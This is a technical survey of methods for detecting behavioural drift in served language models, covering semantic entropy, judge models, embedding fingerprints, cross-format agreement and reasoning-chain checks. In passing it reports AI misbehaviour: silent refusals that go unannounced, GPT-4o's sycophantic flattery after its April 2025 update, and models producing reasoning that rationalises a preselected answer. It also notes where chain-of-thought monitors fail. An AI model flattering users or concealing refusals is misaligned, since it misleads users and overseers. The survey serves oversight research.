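All these numbers depend on how the answers are sorted. The simplest method is to search for set phrases. AI Watchman finds most refusals this way, using lists that include "I'm sorry, but" and "I cannot repeat". This method misses refusals worded differently and silent refusals, in which the model returns something else without saying so. When Dai and colleagues sent the article "Abortion" to GPT-4.1 100 times, 12 of the replies were silent refusals, which AI Watchman leaves out of its refusal rate. Silent refusals are more common in newer models such as GPT-5, so the gap between GPT-5's refusal rate of 1.2% and GPT-4.1's 3.9% probably overstates how much more willing GPT-5 is to comply.

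A more general method uses mutual entailment, treating two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compare each new answer with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if the two imply each other. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. A language model makes each comparison and is given the question, because "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" only as an answer to a question about France's capital. The entropy of the resulting groups is called semantic entropy.

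Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, it distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on the probabilities of the exact wordings. They note that the method does not help with errors a model makes consistently. The same weakness underlies the 3/16/1 case, because a model that reliably gives bad advice has low entropy.

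Entailment can also be too strict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year does not imply the day, so the method put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. The problem is worse for long answers. Two page-long answers giving medical advice rarely imply each other in every detail, so twenty such answers could form twenty groups both before and after a real change. Farquhar and colleagues handled biographies by splitting them into single claims, generating questions that each claim would answer, and sampling new answers to those questions. Limiting answers to one sentence would be simpler, but a monitor might then miss a shift that appears only in longer ones.

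To use the method over time, the tester must also sort the old and new answers together. Groups formed separately in March and June have no common labels, which are needed to compute total variation.

Later work has mostly examined errors in the sorting and counting. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that samples of ten answers, the usual number, underestimate entropy on average because they miss rare meanings. Their correction draws on methods ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. It relies partly on the share of answers whose meaning occurs only once. In the baseline above, that share is 1 in 20, which suggests that unseen meanings account for about 5% of the probability, so one new meaning among the next twenty answers would be unremarkable. The bias also shrinks as the sample grows,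 so a monitor that collects 10 answers at baseline and 50 later would probably show a rise in entropy even if the model had not changed.

*Position* (2026) argues that semantic entropy and its variants are all forms of clustering, and that bad clustering inflates the entropy by splitting one belief into several groups. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* that the opposite error, merging different meanings, makes the entropy too low. They group answers by the distance between their embeddings instead of by entailment. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent texts. Each group has a real answer at its centre, which makes the group easy to inspect. But they use known correct answers to tune how compact a group must be for each model and dataset. A monitor cannot retune its rule whenever the model might have changed,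 because the new rule could create an apparent shift or hide a real one.

### Judge models

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of this research, also covers methods in which a general-purpose language model sorts the answers. Such a judge is more flexible than an entailment test because the tester can instruct it to ignore the difference between a date and a year, or to sort long answers by a single question, such as whether they support stopping the tablets.

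However, the judge is often a served model too, and its provider can change it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) shows that scores can change while the answers being judged stay the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), successive versions of three open-weight models graded the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but its written justifications were still specific to each proposal and every response had the right format, so routine software checks would have found nothing wrong. These judges gave grades. Sorting answers into a few clear groups may be easier, but that needs testing for each judge and panel.

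The safest option is an open-weight judge that the tester runs with fixed weights, software, settings and instructions. For a judge behind an API, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes using anchors, which are fixed texts that people have already scored. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals. A change in the monitored product cannot affect these texts, so a lasting change in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. In Li's test, an unannounced switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash triggered the judge alarm in all 60 runs, and the method never attributed the change to the product.

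A monitor with stored baseline answers can also guard against changes in the judge by giving it old and new answers together, in random order and without dates. A new version of the judge may sort the answers less well, but it treats both sets alike, so it should not create a false shift.

### Embedding distance and Stability Monitor

Embeddings can also be used to compare answers without sorting them. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists agree, with 1 as the maximum. This takes little compute and works on answers of any kind, but the similarity often depends more on wording than on meaning. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gives a similarity of 0.96. Negating the original sentence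 gives a higher similarity, 0.98, even though it reverses the meaning.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used 8,327 texts to test whether embedding similarity reflects meaning. Each text was paired with a faithful rewrite and a near-copy containing one false detail, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. A small general-purpose embedding model rated the false copy as closer to the original in 99.58% of cases. The test is severe because the rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, while the false copies had almost the same length and wording. Special training raised the share of correct choices from 0.42% to 29.37%.

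Changes in text length alone can produce a trend in embedding similarity. An earlier study by Liu used embeddings and found that conservative comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, and 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained. Changes in length had therefore produced most of the finding. A monitor can run the same check by replacing real answers with random ones of equal length. If the shift remains, length explains it. Some embedding models are much less sensitive to length than others.

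Stability Monitor applies embeddings to commercial endpoints. As Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, explain, it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, several times per prompt, and stores the embeddings of the responses as a fingerprint. It then compares each new fingerprint with the baseline, typically every few hours. For each prompt, the energy distance is

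2 × (average distance between an old and a new response) − (average distance between two old responses) − (average distance between two new responses)

If nothing has changed, old and new responses differ from each other about as much as responses within each set do, so the result is close to zero. The monitor sums the distances for all prompts, obtains a p-value with a permutation test, and accumulates evidence over successive fingerprints. When the evidence crosses a threshold, it records a change and uses the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

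Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves, taking one fingerprint an hour. It detected a switch to a different model family, a newer version, different serving software or 8-bit quantization at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each change set off one alarm, with no others before or after it. That is encouraging, but a few trials cannot establish a false-alarm rate.

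They also compared companies that host Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint set off an alarm. DeepInfra may have changed its service constantly, or it may have spread requests over servers that behaved differently, and the alarms don't show which. A hardware change at another host, Parasail, caused one alarm. The company confirmed in December that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

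Energy distance responds to both meaning and style. If all answers form two groups a distance d apart, and a share δ of them moves from one group to the other, the energy distance is 2dδ². The 35% shift in the worked example gives 0.245d, so the result depends on how far apart the embedding model places the groups. Adeola's average similarities correspond to distances of about 0.13 for a false detail and 0.59 for a faithful rewrite. The same shift would therefore give an energy distance of about 0.03 if the new answers contained a false detail, and 0.14 if they were only longer and worded differently.

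A small distance can be statistically significant if it is consistent, so Stability Monitor might well detect the false detail. But the size of the distance does not reliably indicate how much the meaning has changed. The validation supports this, since the monitor immediately detected a change when new serving software ran the same weights. Leshin and colleagues do not name their prompts or embedding model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of any reported distance comes from a change in meaning.

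Combining the results from all prompts can also hide a shift in one safety prompt, because the other prompts vary randomly. Li found something similar with judge scores. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did. Anyone who cares about refusals or medical advice should track those results separately.

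### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Even a large, real shift in meaning is easy to misinterpret. Chen and colleagues first reported GPT-4's results on prime numbers in July 2023, and *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple maths problem 98% of the time to just 2%* (Confino, 2023) presented them to Fortune's readers as a collapse in accuracy. But the test contained only primes, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero, though neither can do arithmetic. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a flip in the model's default answer, which is the 3/16/1 case on a large scale and which many readers mistook for lost ability.

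The revised paper adds 500 composites, which makes it possible to distinguish a flipped default from a loss of ability. The March version labeled 98% of the primes and 29% of the composites as prime, compared with 2.4% and 0.2% for the June version. The default had flipped, but the March version had also been much better at telling primes from composites. Much of that advantage came from its written reasoning, as its accuracy was 84.0% with the instruction to think step by step and 59.6% without it. The instruction made practically no difference to the June version, which did not follow it. A panel should therefore include questions with different correct answers, so that a flipped default and a loss of ability produce different patterns.

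A single answer can also be ambiguous. In March, GPT-3.5 often began its answer with "No" and then reasoned that the number was prime. A program that reads only the first word and a judge that reads the whole text would classify such an answer differently, so the tester has to decide in advance which part counts.

Chen and colleagues also found changes that comparing only accuracy or only meaning would have missed. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones. On programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed everything that was not code, 70% of the June answers passed the tests, compared with 52%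 in March. The formatting marks would still have broken any customer's program that ran the answers directly.

### The GPT-4o release

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shifted the meaning of answers towards flattery and agreement, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI reports that the update passed its review and combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The changes were meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, stored memories and recent data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

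Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on maths, coding, chat and personality, ran safety checks that focused mostly on malicious users, and gave it to a small group of ordinary users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The user trial could not make up for this because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and a flattering model does well on all three if people enjoy flattery.

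The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom were concerned about the change in tone and style, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and satisfied trial users, and released the update. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. The next day it began to withdraw the update, which took about 24 hours. Within five days, users could have received answers from three different served models under the same name.

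A panel like the one described above could have compared the old and new versions before the release. It would have needed prompts that invite flattery, such as a bad business plan or a user's decision to stop taking medicine, and a way to sort answers by whether they endorse the user's view. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, so nobody knows how clear the result would have been. The testers' remarks also suggest that a monitor should take some account of style, because a method that compared only factual claims could have missed the change in tone, the one sign people noticed before the release.

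OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also says it will block a release over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good.

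## Disagreement between formats of the same question

A prompt panel repeats the same questions over time to show whether the answers change. Cross-format agreement is the share of questions that get the same answer when only the format differs. It takes a single day to measure, but the result means little unless it is compared with the model's usual level.

### Four kinds of variation

A tester can change a question's layout, wording, answer type or medium. Changing the layout could mean putting a semicolon instead of a line break between the examples in a prompt. Changing the wording means asking for the same thing in other words. Changing the answer type means turning a multiple-choice question into a true/false statement, a sentence with a gap or an open question. Changing the medium means presenting the same problem in prose, code or formal logic. The experiments below vary layout, wording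 and answer type, so they bear only indirectly on Ruiz's example of text and code contradicting each other, which involves a change of medium.

All versions of a question must have the same correct answer, and rewording can easily change it. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) used software to replace medical terms with synonyms. The software replaced "fever" with "pyrexia", which means the same thing, but it also replaced "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

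The same problem affects a more striking result in *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026). Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 statistical results for 127 genes and asked for the 20 most likely to be real findings. Over ten runs of the same prompt at temperature 0, each model returned nearly the same list. But between two prompts that Riasat calls semantically equivalent, Gemini's lists shared only 3 of 20 genes, GPT-5.2's shared 17, and Claude's were identical.

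The two prompts, printed in the appendix, give different instructions. One tells the model to weigh the size of the effect together with the statistical evidence. The other tells it to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. A model that follows instructions should give different lists, so Gemini's low overlap may mean that it followed the prompts correctly. Claude's perfect overlap is not a sign of quality. When Claude received an almost identical prompt, none of its genes matched the reference list, and in a related task it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

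### Why the format changes the answer

Training can improve a skill in one question format without improving it in others. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* reports the results of giving GLM4-9B, a small open-weight model, extra training on multiple-choice questions alone. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 47.7% to 53.2%, but it stayed at 26.6% on open versions of the same kind of question and fell from 24.8% to 22.6% on fill-in versions.

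Layout can affect which parts of the prompt a model uses. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with a dictionary task, where the prompt lists keys with their values and then asks for the value of one key. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the character between the examples. The researchers also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The attention score of the right key was 25% higher with line breaks between the examples than with spaces.

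Two questions that depend on the same fact can also trigger different computations. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open-weight models to compare pairs of items on ten attributes, such as the lengths of rivers and the populations of cities. Each pair appeared in both orders and in six wordings, three asking for the larger and three for the smaller. In separate prompts, the models stated the values themselves. Comparing these numbers would have given the right answer more often than the models' direct comparisons did. A model may thus give 1,000 km for one river and 800 km for another, yet name the second as longer.

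To find what drives the comparisons instead, Lehmann and colleagues built a subset of questions in which four factors varied independently: which name came first, which was more famous, which had stronger associations with words such as "longest", and whether the model's own numbers were right. Order was the strongest shortcut. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. Fame mattered less, raising accuracy by a tenth to a quarter when the more famous item was also the larger. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on these shortcuts predicted their choices better than their own numbers did. Larger models relied more on their numbers, especially when those were accurate.

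Reasoning before the answer raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by only 5 to 9 percentage points, and the agreement between their answers and their own numbers by about as much. In many of the reasoning chains that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

### Large spreads and how much of them is real

Su and colleagues measured the effect of prompt layout by changing only the character between the worked examples, trying 30 in all. They report the accuracy spread (best result minus worst) on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

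| Model | Best on MMLU | Worst on MMLU | Spread on MMLU (points) | Spread on ARC-Challenge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 | – |

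*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), an overview of this research, cites an even larger spread of 76 points between equivalent formats. But a spread depends only on the highest and lowest results. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 characters with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an outlier. Stating in the prompt which character separated the examples partly avoided the effect, raising Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on varied separators did not help.

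Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many evaluations look for an exact string in the reply or compare the probabilities of the answer options, and both methods can miss a right answer in an unexpected form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and scored the answers both with these usual methods and with a language model as judge. Under the usual scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

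Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more a fault of evaluation than of the models, but their human check only partly supports this. People marked the answers to 300 questions, each asked in 12 versions. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same across all versions. For the other 27%, the answer was right in some versions and wrong in others. Average accuracy hardly changed between versions because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

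### Agreement and its dependence on accuracy

A monitor should therefore count flips, the questions whose answer differs between formats, as well as compare average accuracies. Some answers change even when the format stays the same. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a second run of about 25,000 benchmark questions on an unchanged model changed 1.3% of the verdicts from right to wrong or vice versa. A run on different hardware changed 2.7%.

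Open-ended tasks are much noisier. In *DecompressionLM* (2026), a model's lists of legal concepts shared 27% to 33% of their concepts when the prompt was the same and 22% when it was worded differently. Someone who saw only the 22% would have blamed the wording for differences that mostly occurred even when the prompt stayed the same.

Agreement has another weakness, which is that it depends on accuracy. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions in two formats, is right 90% of the time in each, and makes its errors independently. The two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

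0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If accuracy falls to 80% in both formats, agreement becomes

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Agreement has fallen by 14 points, even though the format has no more effect than before. The alarm would be justified because the model is worse, but it would only show a loss of accuracy that an ordinary test could also have shown.

A measure called error consistency separates the two effects. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use it as a starting point for comparing different models, and the same formula works for two formats of one model:

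k = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement, and E is the agreement expected at the measured accuracies if errors in the two formats were independent. In both calculations above, A equals E, so k is zero. In practice k is usually positive, because a hard question tends to be hard in any format. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in both formats and its results agree on 94% of questions.

- At the start, k = (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.67.
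- If accuracy falls to 80% and agreement to 88%, k = (0.88 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.63. Lost accuracy explains most of the fall in agreement.
- If accuracy stays at 90% and agreement falls to 88%, k = (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.33. The format has begun to matter more.

The accuracy spread is zero in all three cases.

Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for chance agreement, does not solve this problem because it estimates chance agreement from how often each answer occurs, without regard to accuracy. If half the correct answers are "yes", chance agreement is 50% at either accuracy, and kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.36 in the example with independent errors. When questions have more than two options, error consistency also has a flaw, because it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues propose a variant, CAPA, that counts them as disagreement.

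The correction removes much of the signal's practical appeal. A provider could measure raw agreement on real users' questions without knowing the right answers. Calculating error consistency requires knowing the accuracy in each format, and a provider that can measure accuracy can monitor it directly. But raw agreement can stay high even when a model is bad. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, so it would probably have given the same answer to most rewordings of the question of whether a number is prime.

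### Matched questions and multi-format training

The study of GLM4-9B makes the most careful comparison of answer types. Its questions come from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Four language models picked out the questions that make sense without the answer options, rewrote each in four formats (multiple choice, true/false, fill-in and open) with three wordings per format, and checked one another's work. This left 11,842 questions in 142,104 versions. People checked a sample of the rewrites and found that 91.7% kept the correct answer, so even a perfect model would show some disagreement.

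A model counts as solving a question in a given format if it answers at least two of the three wordings correctly. Before any extra training, GLM4-9B solved 76.7% of questions in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. The study's robustness score is the second figure divided by the first, here 15.8%.

This score overstates the model's inconsistency. Random guessing would solve half of the true/false versions, so the model may have solved many questions "in at least one format" by luck. Fill-in answers are much harder to guess, but the model is still often inconsistent on questions it answers correctly in that format. Of the questions that GLM4-9B solved as fill-ins, it solved only about half in all four formats.

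The proposed remedy is to train on several formats. After fine-tuning on all four versions of every training question, GLM4-9B solved 19.6% of the test questions in all formats, and its robustness score rose to 21.3%. A smaller variant converted only the 30% of training questions on which the model's results varied most between formats, and it achieved 72% of the improvement in robustness. The same amount of training on multiple choice alone left the share of questions solved in all formats at 12.1% and lowered the robustness score to 14.8%, so the improvement came from the variety of formats rather than the extra training.

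It is harder to tell whether the model became more consistent or only more accurate. Its accuracy rose in every format, and both agreement and the robustness score rise with accuracy. If errors in the four formats were independent, the measured accuracies alone would have raised the score from about 2% to 5%. Higher accuracy may therefore account for a good part of the observed 5.5-point gain.

Larger models also tend to be more consistent across formats. GLM4-32B scored 28.9% without extra training, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also finds that sensitivity falls as models within a family grow. Separators may be an exception, since Llama-3.1-70B was almost as sensitive to them on MMLU as the 8B version. If a provider quietly switched to a smaller model, cross-format agreement would probably fall, but accuracy probably would too.

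### Whether a fall in agreement gives warning

All these studies compare formats at a single point in time. No published study appears to track cross-format agreement across successive versions of a served model, or to test whether a fall in agreement predicts later errors.

The nearest substitute is an experiment on wording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 to judge whether a passage answers a search query, and measured their sensitivity to the wording of the instruction before and after. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of a ranking score (0 to 1) across ten wordings. It fell from 0.091 to between 0.027 and 0.030 in the smallest model, and from 0.033 to about 0.015 in the middle one. In the largest, it fell from 0.013 to 0.009 with one training instruction and rose to 0.019 with the other. Neither change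 is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between them is.

Average performance improved in all of these cases, so a monitor that tracked only sensitivity could have raised an alarm about a model that had improved. The scoring method also affected the direction of the change. On a product-search task, the largest model's sensitivity appeared to rise after fine-tuning when Choi scored its written answers, but fell or stayed about the same when Choi compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

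Results on quantization are similarly mixed. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) gave models the same task in five wordings. For many models, the wording determined whether quantization appeared to increase or reduce biased answers, so a test with only one wording could have shown either result. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), quantization generally preserved or reduced accuracy, but the models' consistency in which language they used could improve or worsen. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that some quantized Qwen models still solved maths problems correctly but were worse at presenting the answer in the required form. A strict scoring program would mark these answers wrong, and a presentation problem could then look like a contradiction between formats.

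Tracking flips within a single format, where an answer changes from correct to incorrect or the reverse, may be a strong alternative to comparing formats. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, 4-bit quantization flipped the results on 12.6% of questions, about ten times as many as a simple rerun did. The flips went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so accuracy changed by less than two points. Comparing the new results with stored old ones would have revealed the flips without asking any questions in a second format.

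If a model only slightly favours the right answer, a small deterioration may make it answer wrongly in one format but not yet in another. Agreement between formats and accuracy then fall at the same time, so agreement does not give an earlier signal, though its fall is larger and may be easier to detect. For example, if 4% of questions go from right in both formats to wrong in one, half of them in each format, agreement falls by 4 points and accuracy in each format by 2.

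Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, offer a way to test cross-format agreement on individual questions, though they did not test it themselves. They tried to predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update. A signal counted as useful only if it improved on predictions made from the new model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple maths. Measures of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities helped more often with hard maths and code, but no signal was best everywhere.

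An experiment on open-weight models could settle much of this. The tester would degrade several models in small steps, for example by reducing their precision from 8 bits per weight to 3, and would include harmless changes as controls. At each step, the models would answer a few hundred questions with known answers in four formats, several times each. The tester would compare accuracy, error consistency between formats, and changes from the stored answers in one format. Each measure would need the same false-alarm rate on the unchanged model and the same number of queries, since asking a question in four formats takes four times as many queries as asking it in one.

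If error consistency crossed its threshold at an earlier step than the other two measures, cross-format agreement would be a leading indicator for that kind of degradation. If it crossed at the same step or later, testing the extra formats would take more work without giving earlier warning. The same data would also show whether the questions on which formats disagree at one step are the ones the model answers incorrectly at the next, and whether disagreement predicts these errors better than the model's confidence does.

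## Deterioration of reasoning chains

A reasoning chain can contain a false step, skip a step, repeat itself, keep reversing its conclusions, or end in an answer that the reasoning does not support. Comparing answers across dates or formats cannot reveal these faults if the answer stays the same.

### A right answer with a wrong step

Suppose a box holds 3 packs of pens. Each pack contains 5 blue pens and as many red pens as there are packs in the box. Asked how many pens the box holds, a model writes:

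1. Packs per box = 3.
2. Red pens per pack = 3.
3. Pens per pack = packs per box + blue pens per pack = 3 + 5 = 8.
4. Pens per box = 3 × 8 = 24.

The answer is right, but step 3 adds the number of packs instead of the number of red pens in each pack. The mistake doesn't change the answer because both numbers are 3, so the response passes both a test of answer accuracy and a check of the arithmetic. If each pack held one more red pen, the right answer would be 3 × 9 = 27, but the same reasoning would still give 24.

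Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often this happens in iGSM, a generator of artificial school maths problems. The generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check a whole chain. The researchers trained small models on correct chains for problems with up to 15 operations. The share of right answers that came with an invalid chain was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid chains at 23 operations had no error of form or arithmetic, and nearly all of those used the wrong inputs, as in step 3 above.

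These models had only 124 million weights, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial models. But the models stayed the same throughout, and only the problems got harder. Unlike a fixed prompt panel, a monitor that samples real conversations could therefore show worse reasoning simply because users have begun to ask harder questions.

### Checking the steps

A program can check every step only if it is given the problem's structure. For ordinary text, the usual tool is a judge model that reads the chain and lists the faulty steps. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 200 solutions to competition maths problems in which people had marked the errors. The paper's main score, out of 100, combines the share of faulty steps a judge flags with the share of sound steps it does not flag.

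Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 for about $0.40 per solution. Three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, scored 82.3 for about $0.06 when they judged separately and then debated. Merging their verdicts without a debate scored 80.3 for about $0.03. At these prices, checking a panel of 100 prompts with 20 chains each would cost about $120 per round with the three debating copies and $790 with Opus, and longer chains would cost more.

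People cannot easily replace the judges. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who looked for errors in reasoning chains complained that the chains were too long and repetitive, and they had trouble following self-corrections and abrupt jumps.

Judges also flag many chains that end in the right answer. Wang and colleagues had a jury read 1,920 chains that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super wrote for problems from AIME, a US school maths contest. The jury flagged 97% of the chains with a wrong answer and 33% of those with a right answer. Nobody checked how many of the flags on right answers were justified. A monitor should therefore look for a rise above the model's usual flag rate and ignore single flags.

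Judges that do well in maths may do badly elsewhere. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked three OpenAI models to judge analyses of security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the chain, the final answer and a reference answer. They chose the right label ("correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect") for 42% of one model's analyses, while labelling everything "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, they labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses "incorrect". When given stricter instructions, they passed almost nothing.

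The judges unanimously passed an analysis claiming that a null character in the middle of a text would make a program reserve too little memory. This flaw does not exist, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the first null character. A step checker has to catch this kind of error, where an argument sounds expert but gets one technical fact wrong.

The questions in a prompt panel usually have known answers, which can be shown to the judge. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with eight judges on their physics solutions. When the final answer was wrong, giving the judges the answer key raised the share of chains they flagged by 30 percentage points, since they could detect an error just by comparing the two answers. When the final answer was right but a step was false, the judges flagged about 52% of chains without the key and 44% with it, a difference that could be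 due to chance.

An answer key can also mislead the judge if the key is wrong. When the researchers told seven of the judges that a chain's wrong answer was correct, the share of chains flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key. This is a realistic problem, since 16 of the 99 benchmark questions they reviewed closely had a faulty reference answer. A monitor that already measures accuracy separately should not show the judge the key.

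Skipped steps are harder to detect than false ones because every sentence in the chain may be true. In iGSM, a program detects when a chain uses a quantity it never defined. In ordinary text, a judge has to decide whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and the result depends on how much detail the instructions require. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing justification as an error unless it led to a false claim, so a judge using their definition would pass a chain with large gaps. PRMBench, a test for step checkers described in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), covers missing conditions, redundant steps and invalid steps. A tester who cares about gaps should first check the judge on examples of that kind.

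### Loops

Exact repetition is the easiest fault to measure. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens occurs at least 20 times. The check requires no model and almost no compute. But it detects a repeating 50-token passage only after about 1,000 tokens, and it may never detect a model that keeps making the same point in new words.

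In one study, nine open-weight reasoning models answered AIME problems, giving 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. All nine looped (repeated the same text) at low temperatures, and smaller models did so more often. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on reasoning chains from the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. A provider that quietly switched to a smaller model or lowered the temperature could therefore cause more loops. Harder questions could also cause more loops, since OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

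Pipis and colleagues trace loops to errors in learning. Suppose that at some point in the training examples, the chain moves forward 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. Returning is easy to learn, but the right way forward is hard, and the model cannot distinguish it from four wrong ones, so it divides the 70% equally among all five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most likely single action, and at temperature 0 the model picks it every time. In general, if the examples return with probability p and there are n indistinguishable ways forward, each gets probability (1 − p)/n, and the model loops when this is less than p.

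A small model trained to find its way through a network with five branches reproduced the effect. At temperature 0 it kept returning to the start and reached the goal in only 5% of cases, while guessing a branch would have succeeded in 20%. A higher temperature broke the loops but did not correct what the model had learned. In a version whose training examples sometimes explored wrong branches, routes at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

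Small errors can also make a model loop, because they tend to recur. In another version of the task, every branch was equally worth trying, but the model ranked one slightly higher, and its top-ranked branch stayed the same on 80% of successive visits. At temperature 0, it kept retrying the same branches and reached the goal in 44% of cases, compared with about 99% with some randomness.

Raising the temperature can therefore hide deterioration. If a provider raises it in response to complaints about loops, the repetition score returns to normal, but the reasoning chains may still be longer than necessary.

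*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that checks every two steps whether the work has stalled and, if so, adds advice to the agent's prompt. One version uses a language model as a judge and takes about 11% of the running time. The other probes the agent's internal activity, which adds no measurable time but requires access to that activity.

They measure repetition by word overlap, which is the number of distinct words two successive steps share divided by the number of distinct words in the two steps combined. "The pump is broken" and "The device has failed" share one word out of seven and score 0.14, though they mean much the same. "If the sentence is true, it is false" and "If the sentence is false, it is true" score 1, though the second makes a new point.

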